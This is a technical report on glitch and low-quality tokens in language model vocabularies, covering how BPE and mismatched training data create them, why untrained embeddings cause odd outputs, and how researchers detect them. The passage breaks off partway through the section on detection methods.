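# How low-quality tokens in a language model's vocabulary can cause hallucination, degraded output and misuse

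## What is a vocabulary, and what makes a token low-quality?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a phrase or a few bytes that the model handles as a single unit. The model's vocabulary is its list of tokens, which developers fix before training begins and normally don't change afterwards. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Google's 2024 Gemma models have 256,000.

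Most entries in a vocabulary are common words, word endings and punctuation, but a small share are unexpected. GPT-2's vocabulary contains Reddit user names and scraps of code from online shops, and GPT-4o's contains phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. When one of these tokens appears in a prompt, the model may treat it as a different word, or respond with an insult or gibberish. It is harder to say whether such tokens cause problems in everyday use or help people get harmful answers out of a model, because that depends on what exactly is wrong with the token.

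### From text to numbers and back

Before the model receives any text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The space before a word is usually part of the token, so " practitioner", with its space, is entry 32110 in GPT-2. The number only identifies a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that the model uses to represent the token. These values start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with related uses have similar lists.

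The model receives a token's embedding, not its letters. A person can see that "practition" is most of "practitioner", but GPT-2 represents them as rows 17629 and 32110 of its embedding table, which are unrelated until training gives them related values.

Writing works the other way round. The model's layers turn the embeddings of the text so far into an internal state, h, which is another list of numbers. The output matrix holds one row, uᵢ, for every entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying that row by the state, number by number, and adding up the products gives the entry's score, zᵢ = uᵢ · h. (Some models, GPT-2 among them, use a single table for both reading and writing.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

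pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a vocabulary had only three entries, with scores of 2, 1 and −3. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since an exponential is never zero, every entry has some chance of being picked at every step, even one that is a lottery advertisement. In a good model, training makes the chance of an absurd token tiny, just as it gives embeddings their meaning. A token that training hardly affected can therefore have a poor embedding when the model reads it, or the wrong probability when the model chooses what to write.

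### Building a vocabulary by merging

An algorithm builds the vocabulary, usually byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE to machine translation, where systems with a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words had no good way to handle words outside the list.

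In their version BPE starts from single characters. It counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, puts that token in place of the pair everywhere, and counts again. The developer decides only how many rounds to run. Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pair e+s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair s+t also occurs nine times, and if ties go to whichever pair comes first in the corpus, "es" becomes the first new token. Here are seven rounds, without the end-of-word marker that the original version adds:

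| Round | Pair joined | Count at that moment | New token | Uses left after round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 0 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 3 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 0 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 7 |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | 0 |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | 0 |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | 6 |

The tokenizer now splits the corpus into "low", "low-e-r", "newest" and "w-i-d-est". Four of the seven new tokens ("es", "lo", "ne" and "new") no longer occur in the tokenized corpus. BPE created each of them as a step towards a longer token, and it never deletes tokens. If a model is trained on this corpus and a user then types the ordinary word "new", the tokenizer applies its merges in order, n+e and then ne+w, and produces a token that the model never saw in training.

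*BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) measures this by dividing the count of a pair by the count of a token in it. When "es" joins "t", the pair and "es" both occur nine times, so the ratio is 1 and no "es" remains outside "est". When "est" joins "new", the ratio is 6/9, because "est" is still needed for "widest". The paper's own example is "entucky", which has a ratio of at least 0.9 because it rarely occurs outside "Kentucky", yet standard BPE keeps it in the vocabulary permanently. Sennrich and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that every "safeguar" in their data had been merged into "safeguard". They saw no such leftover tokens at test time and thought the problem would be easy to fix.

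### How bad entries get in

The first route is through leftovers of merging, which are common in real vocabularies. GPT-2, for example, tends to mishandle the token " practition". In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, LessWrong contributor Lao Mein reported finding it only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. Nearly everywhere else, the string was part of the longer tokens " practitioner" and " practitioners". BPE numbers its tokens in the order it makes them, so token numbers can help identify such leftovers. In GPT-2, " TheNitrome" is entry 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42090, which suggests that the shorter string almost never appeared except as the start of the longer one.

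A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's does more damage. It often arises because developers reuse another model's tokenizer, or build one from text that they later filter more strictly. The best evidence comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), which used the weights of many models to identify suspicious tokens. A suspect was confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when prompted to repeat it. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, and only 10 of its 993 suspects were confirmed. OLMo v1.7 uses essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 of its 993 suspects were confirmed. GPT-2's tokenizer shows a similar pattern, with 67 of 999 suspects confirmed in GPT-2 XL and 200 of 999 in GPT-J, an independent model that reused the tokenizer. Both comparisons fit this explanation, but the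 models differ in other ways too, so neither is a controlled experiment.

Dirty data makes the mismatch worse, because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. Land and Bartolo could trace this in StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the tokenizer's data. A single file that repeated a long passage of dummy Latin text produced several of the model's under-trained tokens, and a single list of Wordle solutions produced several more, containing Swiss German dialect words. One sufficiently repetitive file can therefore add tokens to the vocabulary, and the model may then train on that file only once or never.

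The same mechanism makes rare tokens evidence of where a vocabulary came from, since common strings become tokens whatever the sample. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses rare tokens to infer whether a given dataset was used to train a tokenizer.

The last source of low-quality tokens is byte-level merging. Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters so that they can represent any text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, but most Chinese characters take three. The characters 大 ("big"), 天 ("sky") and 夜 ("night") are the byte sequences E5 A4 A7, E5 A4 A9 and E5 A4 9C. BPE ignores character boundaries, so if E5 is often next to A4, it may join the two into a token that holds the first two bytes of many characters but no complete character. On a screen, this token appears as the replacement mark "�". Some single-byte tokens are even less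 useful. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a vocabulary that lists all 256 has thirteen entries that never appear in correctly encoded text.

### Under-trained, incomplete, polluted

"Low-quality token" is an umbrella term for three kinds of entry, and the kinds overlap.

An under-trained token, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, is one that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes such tokens as receiving too few updates during training. Land and Bartolo use the stronger word "untrained" only when there is a clear sign that the token never occurred in that data.

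An incomplete token, like E5 A4 above, holds only some of a character's bytes and cannot be displayed alone. It is not necessarily under-trained, because the tokenizer must split any character that has no entry of its own in the vocabulary into pieces, and a common piece may appear very often in the training data. The problem arises when a model generates an incomplete token without the rest of the character, which produces ill-formed text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers unavoidably allow this.

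A polluted token is one whose text comes from spam, gambling or pornography, such as " 天天中彩票APP" (roughly "win-the-lottery-every-day app") in GPT-4o's vocabulary. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include any Chinese token that is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Both definitions concern a token's content, which is not enough to tell how well a model has learned the token.

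That last point is easy to lose, since the most famous polluted tokens are also under-trained. The two properties are separate, and all four combinations exist:

| | Seen often in training | Seen rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Innocent text** | " greeting" (GPT-2 XL) | " SolidGoldMagikarp" (GPT-J) |
| **Unpleasant text** | " piss" (GPT-2 XL) | " 天天中彩票APP" (GPT-4o) |

The left-hand column rests on measurements in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). In GPT-2 XL, the tokens that the model mishandles tend to lie unusually far from the average of all embeddings. " greeting" and " piss" lie at almost exactly the typical distance from that average, 1.838, as do hundreds of ordinary words, which suggests but does not prove that the model learned them normally. " piss" is crude rather than spam, but a gambling slogan that filled the training data would belong in the same cell.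 The entry for GPT-4o is also an inference, because OpenAI does not publish the model's weights; Land and Bartolo found the lottery phrase by analysing the tokenizer.

The two properties probably cause different problems. The model has learned little about a barely trained token, whatever the token's text is. If a token is a well-learned spam phrase, the model has also learned the spam that usually follows it.

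A fourth term, "glitch token", has two meanings. *Glitch Tokens*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023), uses it for tokens that cause anomalous output. Chizhov and colleagues use it as another name for under-trained tokens. The first meaning is more useful because it describes a behaviour and leaves open whether under-training causes it. This report therefore uses "glitch token" for a token that a model has been shown to mishandle, for example by failing to repeat it.

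### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Public interest in low-quality tokens dates from February 2023 and began with an accidental discovery. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were working on a method for finding the input that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. As they recount in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they had grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters. To learn what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. Over many runs, the same few strings kept appearing, with no visible connection to their clusters: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

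A web search turned up nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then tested an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer every time. Its answers varied anyway. Asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." on one run and on another replied that it didn't know what the user was talking about. Other tokens produced evasions ("I can't hear you"), invented spellings, or a different glitch token.

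To count the anomalous tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins ran all 50,257 tokens through "please repeat" prompts. Two rounds of filtering left 374 problem cases. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused", like "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". They admitted that the line between the two groups was a matter of judgement. A follow-up test with firmer controls gave GPT-J three worked examples of repetition, then a string to repeat. GPT-J correctly repeated 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, compared with all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The nonsense strings are the most important comparison because they show that GPT-J could copy meaningless text when it was made of familiar tokens.

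The name turned out to belong to a member of the Reddit forum r/counting, where users count towards infinity one post at a time and had by then nearly reached five million. *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) quotes a Twitter message in which Watkins said that several of the tokens were handles of forum members, six of them from the top ten of the forum's hall of fame. One top counter, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023). Other strings came from the back ends of online shops and from computer game logs. Watkins and Rumbelow's *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traces one family of Japanese tokens to an ice-cream chain's promotion inside a mobile game.

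Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation, that the tokenizer's data included such pages while the more carefully chosen data that trained the models left many of them out. A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* made the same guess about the counters, whose many posts of bare numbers are an obvious thing to filter. OpenAI's data is not public, so this remains a guess. Lao Mein doubts that exclusion accounts for most glitch tokens, although a search reported in *Glitch Token Catalog* found that most of the documented ones were rare in the dataset examined. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. Whether a token is under-trained depends on the particular model, so an entry that causes problems in one model can be harmless in another.

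ChatGPT stopped failing on these strings by 14 February 2023, apparently after a patch, and the GPT-3 models are now several generations old. Willison noted, however, that GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL" in June 2023. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a different and larger vocabulary, which made the old lists obsolete for OpenAI's newer models but introduced the lottery advertisements. Other developers' vocabularies also contained odd tokens. In January 2025, Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to the token " Nameeee", which the Chinese company DeepSeek's models variously took for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

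## Why does a model misread tokens it rarely saw in training?

If a token never appears in the training data, its embedding receives no gradient, but each training step pushes its row of the output matrix slightly away from the model's typical internal states. Both effects follow from the training equations. How the rest of the model handles the untrained embedding is less certain, and the evidence is limited to a few measurements and some plausible guesses.

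### A token that never appears in the input

At each training step, the model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text. The loss, L = −log pₜ, measures how wrong each prediction was, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program then calculates how much the loss would change if each number in the model rose slightly (the gradient), and adjusts every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

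A token's embedding can affect the loss only if the token occurs in the batch. Otherwise the model doesn't look up the embedding, so its gradient is exactly zero. If the token never occurs in training, the embedding keeps its random initial values.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step to discourage needlessly large values. If η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ is the strength of the decay, the update for an absent token is

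eᵢ ← (1 − ηλ) eᵢ

and after T steps the embedding has (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its original length. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the length. After 100,000 steps, 0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³, or about 5%, is left. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which slows the shrinking: if η averages half of 0.0003, about 22% is left. Decay never changes the direction of the embedding, so a shrunken embedding still points wherever chance first pointed it.

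Decay also affects tokens that the model saw a few times. At the constant rate above, an embedding loses half its length about every 23,000 steps. If a token occurred only early in training, decay therefore erases much of the small updates its embedding received.

The embeddings of untrained tokens differ between models because developers apply weight decay differently. Land and Bartolo found that these embeddings were close to zero in OLMo v1.7, which applies decay to all embeddings. OLMo v1 applies none. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to the weights used in each training step, so tokens absent from training keep short but clearly non-zero embeddings. Using token counts for OLMo v1.7, Land and Bartolo also found that an embedding's length closely tracked how often its token had appeared in training. They suspect that the choice of decay affects how badly a model handles rare tokens, but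 knew of no systematic test in recent models.

### A token that is never the right answer

The output matrix works differently, because the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary at every step, whether or not the entry occurs in the text. Writing the loss in terms of the scores gives

L = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of this with respect to the score zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Since zᵢ = uᵢ · h, the gradient for the token's output row is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, and the simplest form of training makes the update

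uᵢ ← uᵢ − η(pᵢ − yᵢ)h

In the earlier three-entry vocabulary, the probabilities were 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If the first entry was right, its row moves towards the internal state h with a weight of 0.27. Only the right answer's row ever moves towards h, and the second and third rows move away from it with weights of 0.27 and 0.005.

For a token that is never the right answer, yᵢ is always 0. Its row after T steps, leaving decay aside, is its random start minus a sum:

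uᵢ(T) = uᵢ(0) − η Σₜ pᵢ(t) h(t)

The rows for absent tokens start at different random values, but training adds nearly the same total update to each one, because it pushes them all away from the same internal states with similarly small weights. If this total outweighs the random starting values, the rows end up pointing in roughly the same direction.

The sum could also stay small if the internal states pointed in all directions and their pushes cancelled out. This can be ruled out when some direction points away from every internal state. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the states, the smallest region without dents that encloses them all, doesn't contain the origin. In two dimensions, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a negative dot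 product with (−1, −1), so a row can move in that direction and lower its score for both. With a third state at (−1, −1), the hull contains the origin, so any move that lowers one score raises another.

According to the same proof, when such a direction exists, the best row for a never-seen token lies infinitely far along it. Gao and colleagues also argue that the condition nearly always holds in practice because of how models normalise their internal states. The proof assumes that every other weight is already fixed at a good value, which is never true during real training. Real rows also stay finite, because the push weakens as pᵢ approaches zero and weight decay pulls the row back.

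A separate theorem covers tokens that are rare but not absent. Suppose a small share ε of the training signal comes from sentences that contain the token. Then the squared distance between its best row and the best row for a never-seen token is at most

4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

where α measures how sharply curved the loss is on sentences without the token, and β and B limit the curvature and size of the loss on sentences with it. If all three equal 1, a share of one in a thousand keeps the two rows within about 0.06 of each other, and a share of one in 100,000 keeps them within about 0.006. A rare token therefore ends up near the never-seen ones, whatever it means. The theorem again holds all other weights fixed, and it needs α to be above zero, which a penalty on large weights ensures.

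These pushes are tiny because, with a vocabulary of 50,000, an absent token starts with a probability of about 0.00002, which soon falls. They probably still matter because most developers turn gradients into updates with Adam, which divides each update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. A weight with small but consistent gradients can therefore still take steps of ordinary size. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) found that the average squared gradient is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token 100 times rarer than another gets about 10 times the effective learning rate.

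Researchers had often noticed that all of a model's embeddings, including those of common words, sit well away from the origin, and had attributed this to the pushes from wrong answers. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the weights (pᵢ − yᵢ) add up to zero across the vocabulary, as they do in the example above (−0.27 + 0.27 + 0.005, allowing for rounding), so simple gradient descent can't move the average embedding. Adam can move it because it scales up the updates of rare tokens. When they gave all tokens the same scaling in a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average embedding fell from 82% to 3% of the typical embedding's length.

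That experiment explains why the whole cloud of embeddings shifts. The shift doesn't affect what a model writes, because adding the same vector c to every output row adds c · h to every score, and softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The position of absent tokens relative to the others does affect the output, because it keeps their scores low.

Land and Bartolo suggest, as a "working hypothesis" for their version of the output-side account, that the model learns a constant component in its internal state that matches the shared direction of unused tokens, so that it can reliably give them all very low scores. The measurements are consistent with this, since a token's closeness to the average row for unused tokens also tracks its training count in OLMo v1.7. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) likewise describes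 rare tokens as clustering regardless of meaning or grammar, but says it is unclear how much this clustering harms a model's understanding of language.

Frequent tokens affect a model's weights in the opposite way to rare ones, even when their content is unpleasant. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of ethically concerning tokens along strong directions of the output matrix in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The paper infers from the weights that these tokens were over-represented in training, whereas glitch tokens were under-represented. This inference is consistent with the distinction between a token's content and how well a model has learned it.

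### One table or two

When a model uses the same table for reading and writing, the gradient for each row is the sum of the two gradients above. For an absent token, the reading part is zero, but the writing part still pushes the row away from the model's internal states. The model then reads the token using a vector that training adjusted only to make the model less likely to write it.

| Arrangement | Embedding of a token never seen in training | Examples |
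|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, no decay on unused rows | Stays at its random start | OLMo v1, GPT-NeoX |
| Separate tables, decay on all rows | Keeps its random direction and shrinks towards zero | OLMo v1.7 |
| Shared table | Drifts in the direction common to unused tokens | GPT-2, Gemma, Command R |

Two tokens absent from training have similar embeddings if the model uses one table for both input and output, whereas with separate tables their input embeddings are unrelated noise. The similarity under a shared table could explain why the mishandled tokens in GPT-2 XL lie unusually far from the average embedding, although Rumbelow and Watkins measured only the distances, not their cause.

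In *MUTANT* (2025), researchers trained models of about a billion parameters with a shared embedding table and added dummy tokens that never occurred in the data. They averaged the dummies' embeddings and looked for real tokens close to that average. A model with an ordinary BPE tokenizer had many more of these than one whose tokenizer used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases. This would be expected if rare tokens drift towards never-seen ones, but the researchers assumed that closeness to the dummies was a sign of under-training and didn't test that assumption separately.

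When a model has separate tables for reading and writing tokens, it can also learn to read a token without learning to write it. Land and Bartolo found an example in AI21's Jamba model. The marker that opens every text was clearly well trained as an input, but the model never had to write it, and the highest probability it gave the marker in their repetition prompts was about 0.00000001. Failure to repeat a token therefore doesn't prove that the model misread it, because the model may have read it correctly but been unable to write it.

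### From a poor embedding to a wrong answer

Each layer of the model transforms its input vectors in two steps. Attention first moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and each earlier one, producing a score for each comparison. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. A small network called an MLP then transforms each position's vector separately.

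Attention layers learn to compute keys and values from the embeddings of tokens that occur in training. They also compute a key and a value for a token that never occurred, but no training example has corrected the result. Suppose the token's embedding is so short that its key and value are practically zero. Its attention score is then about 0, but softmax still gives it a positive weight. If two ordinary positions have scores of 2 and 1, the three weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so 9% of the layer's attention goes to a position that contributes almost nothing.

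Most models rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. This undoes much of the shrinking caused by weight decay, so the layer receives a vector of nearly normal size in a random direction. A small constant in the rescaling formula keeps the vector small only when the embedding is extremely short. A token absent from training can therefore reach the first layer as almost nothing or as full-strength noise, depending on the model's weight decay and rescaling settings.

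In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, to repeat each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the attention weights and MLP activity as the model first processed the prompts for those tokens, and compared them with recordings for an equal number of tokens it had repeated correctly.

Attention weights for normal tokens followed a smooth distribution clustered at low values, while those for glitch tokens were much more irregular. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the MLP activity to two dimensions, normal tokens gathered around a centre and glitch tokens scattered widely. The two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, the layers closest to the model's output.

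Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar differences. In the Qwen example, most attention weights for normal tokens lay between 0 and 0.2, while those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. In the Mistral example, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model. That may be right, but they chose the glitch tokens by their wrong answers, and a model forms its answer in the last layers. Two groups of prompts that lead to different answers would differ there whatever caused the failure. GlitchProber's repair method provides stronger evidence that the activations matter. It pushes MLP activity back towards normal values, and it repaired about half of the failed tokens on average across five models.

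Another problem is that most of the 6,425 tokens are probably not under-trained. In Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens among their 639 suspects. They used stricter criteria and the version without chat training, but those differences alone can't explain so wide a gap. A model can fail a single request to repeat a token for many reasons, such as a dropped space or an odd symbol. GlitchProber's measurements therefore describe tokens that the model fails to repeat, and don't show how an untrained token behaves inside the model.

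### Ignored, or mistaken for another word?

The model may give odd answers because it ignores the token and responds to the rest of the prompt. A request to repeat a string then becomes a request with the string missing, and "I can't hear you", one of the GPT-3 replies that Rumbelow and Watkins collected, is a fairly sensible answer to that. If several replies fit almost equally well, tiny rounding differences could determine which one the model gives, which may be why the same model gave different answers at temperature 0.

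A model may learn to ignore junk during training, because user names, page dividers and spam in the middle of ordinary text rarely help to predict what comes next. When users inserted junk tokens into the phrase "Paris is the capital of", GPT-2 mostly kept writing about Paris, about as badly as it did without them. But one token, "ertodd", which seems to come from cryptocurrency spam, led to text about cryptocurrency in two of three continuations. These were only a few informal trials, but they suggest that the model ignores some junk tokens and has learned to associate others with particular topics.

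This reasoning applies only to tokens that occurred in training, because a model can't learn to ignore a token it was never trained on. It might treat all unfamiliar vectors alike, but that would be a side effect of what it learned about other tokens.

The other explanation is that the model treats the token as some nearby word in embedding space. ChatGPT would repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", which looks like a fixed substitution of this kind. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. A model asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, described a game about building forts. It correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens. The wrong answer was still about forts, so the model hadn't ignored the token.

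A model has little reason to treat a completely untrained token as its nearest word, because that word is hardly nearer than thousands of others. Llama-2-7b represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. On the cosine similarity scale, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the best match for a random vector among 32,000 randomly spread words would score only about 0.06.

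With a shared table, the nearest neighbours of an absent token are instead other absent tokens. That would fit another observation by Rumbelow and Watkins, that when given some glitch tokens, the model output different ones. A few training examples can also give a token real neighbours, though these may be the wrong ones.

The two explanations may therefore apply to different tokens. The model may answer from context when a token had no training, and mistake the token for another word when it had a little training. This is a conjecture, and GlitchProber's attention measurements don't settle it. A weight between 0.8 and 1 means that one position received at least 80% of the attention, but a distribution of weights doesn't show whether that position held the glitch token. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the token in the prompt would be more informative, because they should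 be nearly the same if the model ignores the token.

Tang and colleagues found evidence that the fault often lies in the token rather than in the text it stands for. They blocked the last merge behind each glitch token, so that the tokenizer split the same text into smaller tokens. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, without changing either model's weights. But their tests for glitch tokens include spelling a token and counting its characters as well as repeating it, and by that standard 17% of Llama's vocabulary is glitchy. A model can fail to count the letters of a word it knows well, so some of the repaired tokens may never have been under-trained.

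### Half a character

An incomplete token can be uninformative even when the model has seen it millions of times. For example, 64 different Chinese characters begin with E5 A4, because the third byte of a Chinese character in UTF-8 supplies six more bits. The token's embedding can record at most what those characters have in common, weighted by how often the token begins each one. The characters are adjacent in Unicode, which orders common Chinese characters by their written components, so they have much less in common than the forms of a single word do.

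The meaning appears only when the model combines the token with its neighbour. The model reads from left to right, so at E5 A4 it doesn't yet have the third byte. At the next position, attention can combine the first two bytes with A7, the last byte of 大, and the layers can then represent "big". A7 is even less useful alone, since it can end characters that begin with many different pairs of bytes.

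A model can interpret several tokens together if the combination occurred often enough in training for the layers to learn it. The tokens can each be common while the combination is rare, as with an unusual character that has no token of its own. Someone can also combine tokens that don't form a valid character, such as the bytes E5 A4 followed by a space. In both cases, each token has a well-trained embedding, but the model has had little or no training on what the tokens mean together.

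## How are faulty tokens found, and how many are there?

Researchers find faulty tokens either by inspecting a model's weights for tokens that received little training, or by giving the model a simple task with each token and recording its failures. They usually confirm faults in less than 1% of a vocabulary with the first method, but find them in 12% to 20% with the second. Much of this gap arises because the two methods define faults differently. Neither method is meant to find polluted tokens, which researchers identify by reading their text.

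### Starting from the weights

Land and Bartolo first test the tokenizer alone. They turn each token's number into text, tokenize that text, and check whether they get the same number back. If not, the token is unreachable, meaning no text a user types will produce it. Cohere's Command R model has more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, and its weights suggest it never trained on any of them.

Whether a token is reachable can also depend on the software version. OLMo v1.7 has over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them seem to have appeared in its training. This mismatch arose partly because an update changed how a tokenizer library behaved.

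Land and Bartolo set aside unreachable and incomplete tokens because they can't automatically build a test prompt around either. An incomplete token might contain only two of the three bytes of a Chinese character, for example, and those bytes aren't valid text on their own. Their counts therefore leave out incomplete tokens, even though byte fragments are a common source of untrained entries.

The next step is to score the remaining tokens. For a model with one shared table, Land and Bartolo take a set R of entries that they already know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserved for later, and average their rows:

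u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ uᵢ, summed over the entries i in R

Each token's score is the cosine distance between its own row and that average:

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

Suppose rows had only two numbers and u_ref were (3, 4). A row of (6, 8) points the same way, so its distance is 0 even though it is twice as long. A row of (4, 3) has a distance of 0.04, and (4, −3), which is at a right angle to u_ref, has a distance of 1. Rows with the smallest distances are the most suspicious, because training pushes the rows of unused tokens in a common direction.

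If the model has separate tables, the score is simply the length of the token's embedding:

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … )

Another score is the length of a token's embedding. The tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most suspect, because weight decay shrinks embeddings that training doesn't otherwise update. This score doesn't require a list of known unused tokens, but it depends on how the developer set the embeddings' starting values and the weight decay. It didn't work for OLMo v1, which had no weight decay, so the cosine score was necessary instead.

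Land and Bartolo also tried removing the direction that all embeddings share before measuring distances. In Gemma 2B, the plain score led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, and two corrected versions led to 3,310 and 2,889. No version was consistently better across the models they tried, so they kept the plain score.

Finally, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model itself, using three prompts designed to make repetition easy. The first shows a device that repeats its input, with about twenty examples that all use the candidate token. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the assistant quotes a nonsense string back. The third repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the candidate's highest probability across those nine positions. They confirm the candidate as under-trained only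 if this maximum is below 1%.

This standard is lenient towards the model. If the model gives a token a 5% chance at just one of the nine positions, the token isn't confirmed. The confirmed tokens are therefore severe cases:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of tested candidates | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
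| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 | 8.3% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 15.6% | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 20.0% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 21.9% | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 61.8% | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 82.6% | 1.62% |

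To see how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses, Land and Bartolo ran the repetition prompts on all 49,575 OLMo v1.7 tokens that they hadn't excluded. They confirmed 191 severe cases, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%, so the shorter search found about 92% of them.

That check may not carry over to models with many more bad tokens. In Qwen1.5 32B, testing confirmed more than four out of five candidates, so there are probably many others just outside the top 2%, and 1.62% should be treated as a minimum. Alibaba built that model's vocabulary by adding about 50,000 entries to one of OpenAI's. The added entries include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text.

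The repetition test can also be wrong about individual tokens. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it, which makes the token look worse than it is. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that the test did not confirm as faulty but that still caused errors. The test missed them because twenty examples in a row give the model far more help than an ordinary prompt does.

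### Searching by cluster or by uncertainty

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that glitch tokens often lie close to one another in embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, drops the clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens, and rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens. It repeats this process until a round changes nothing, then reports all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

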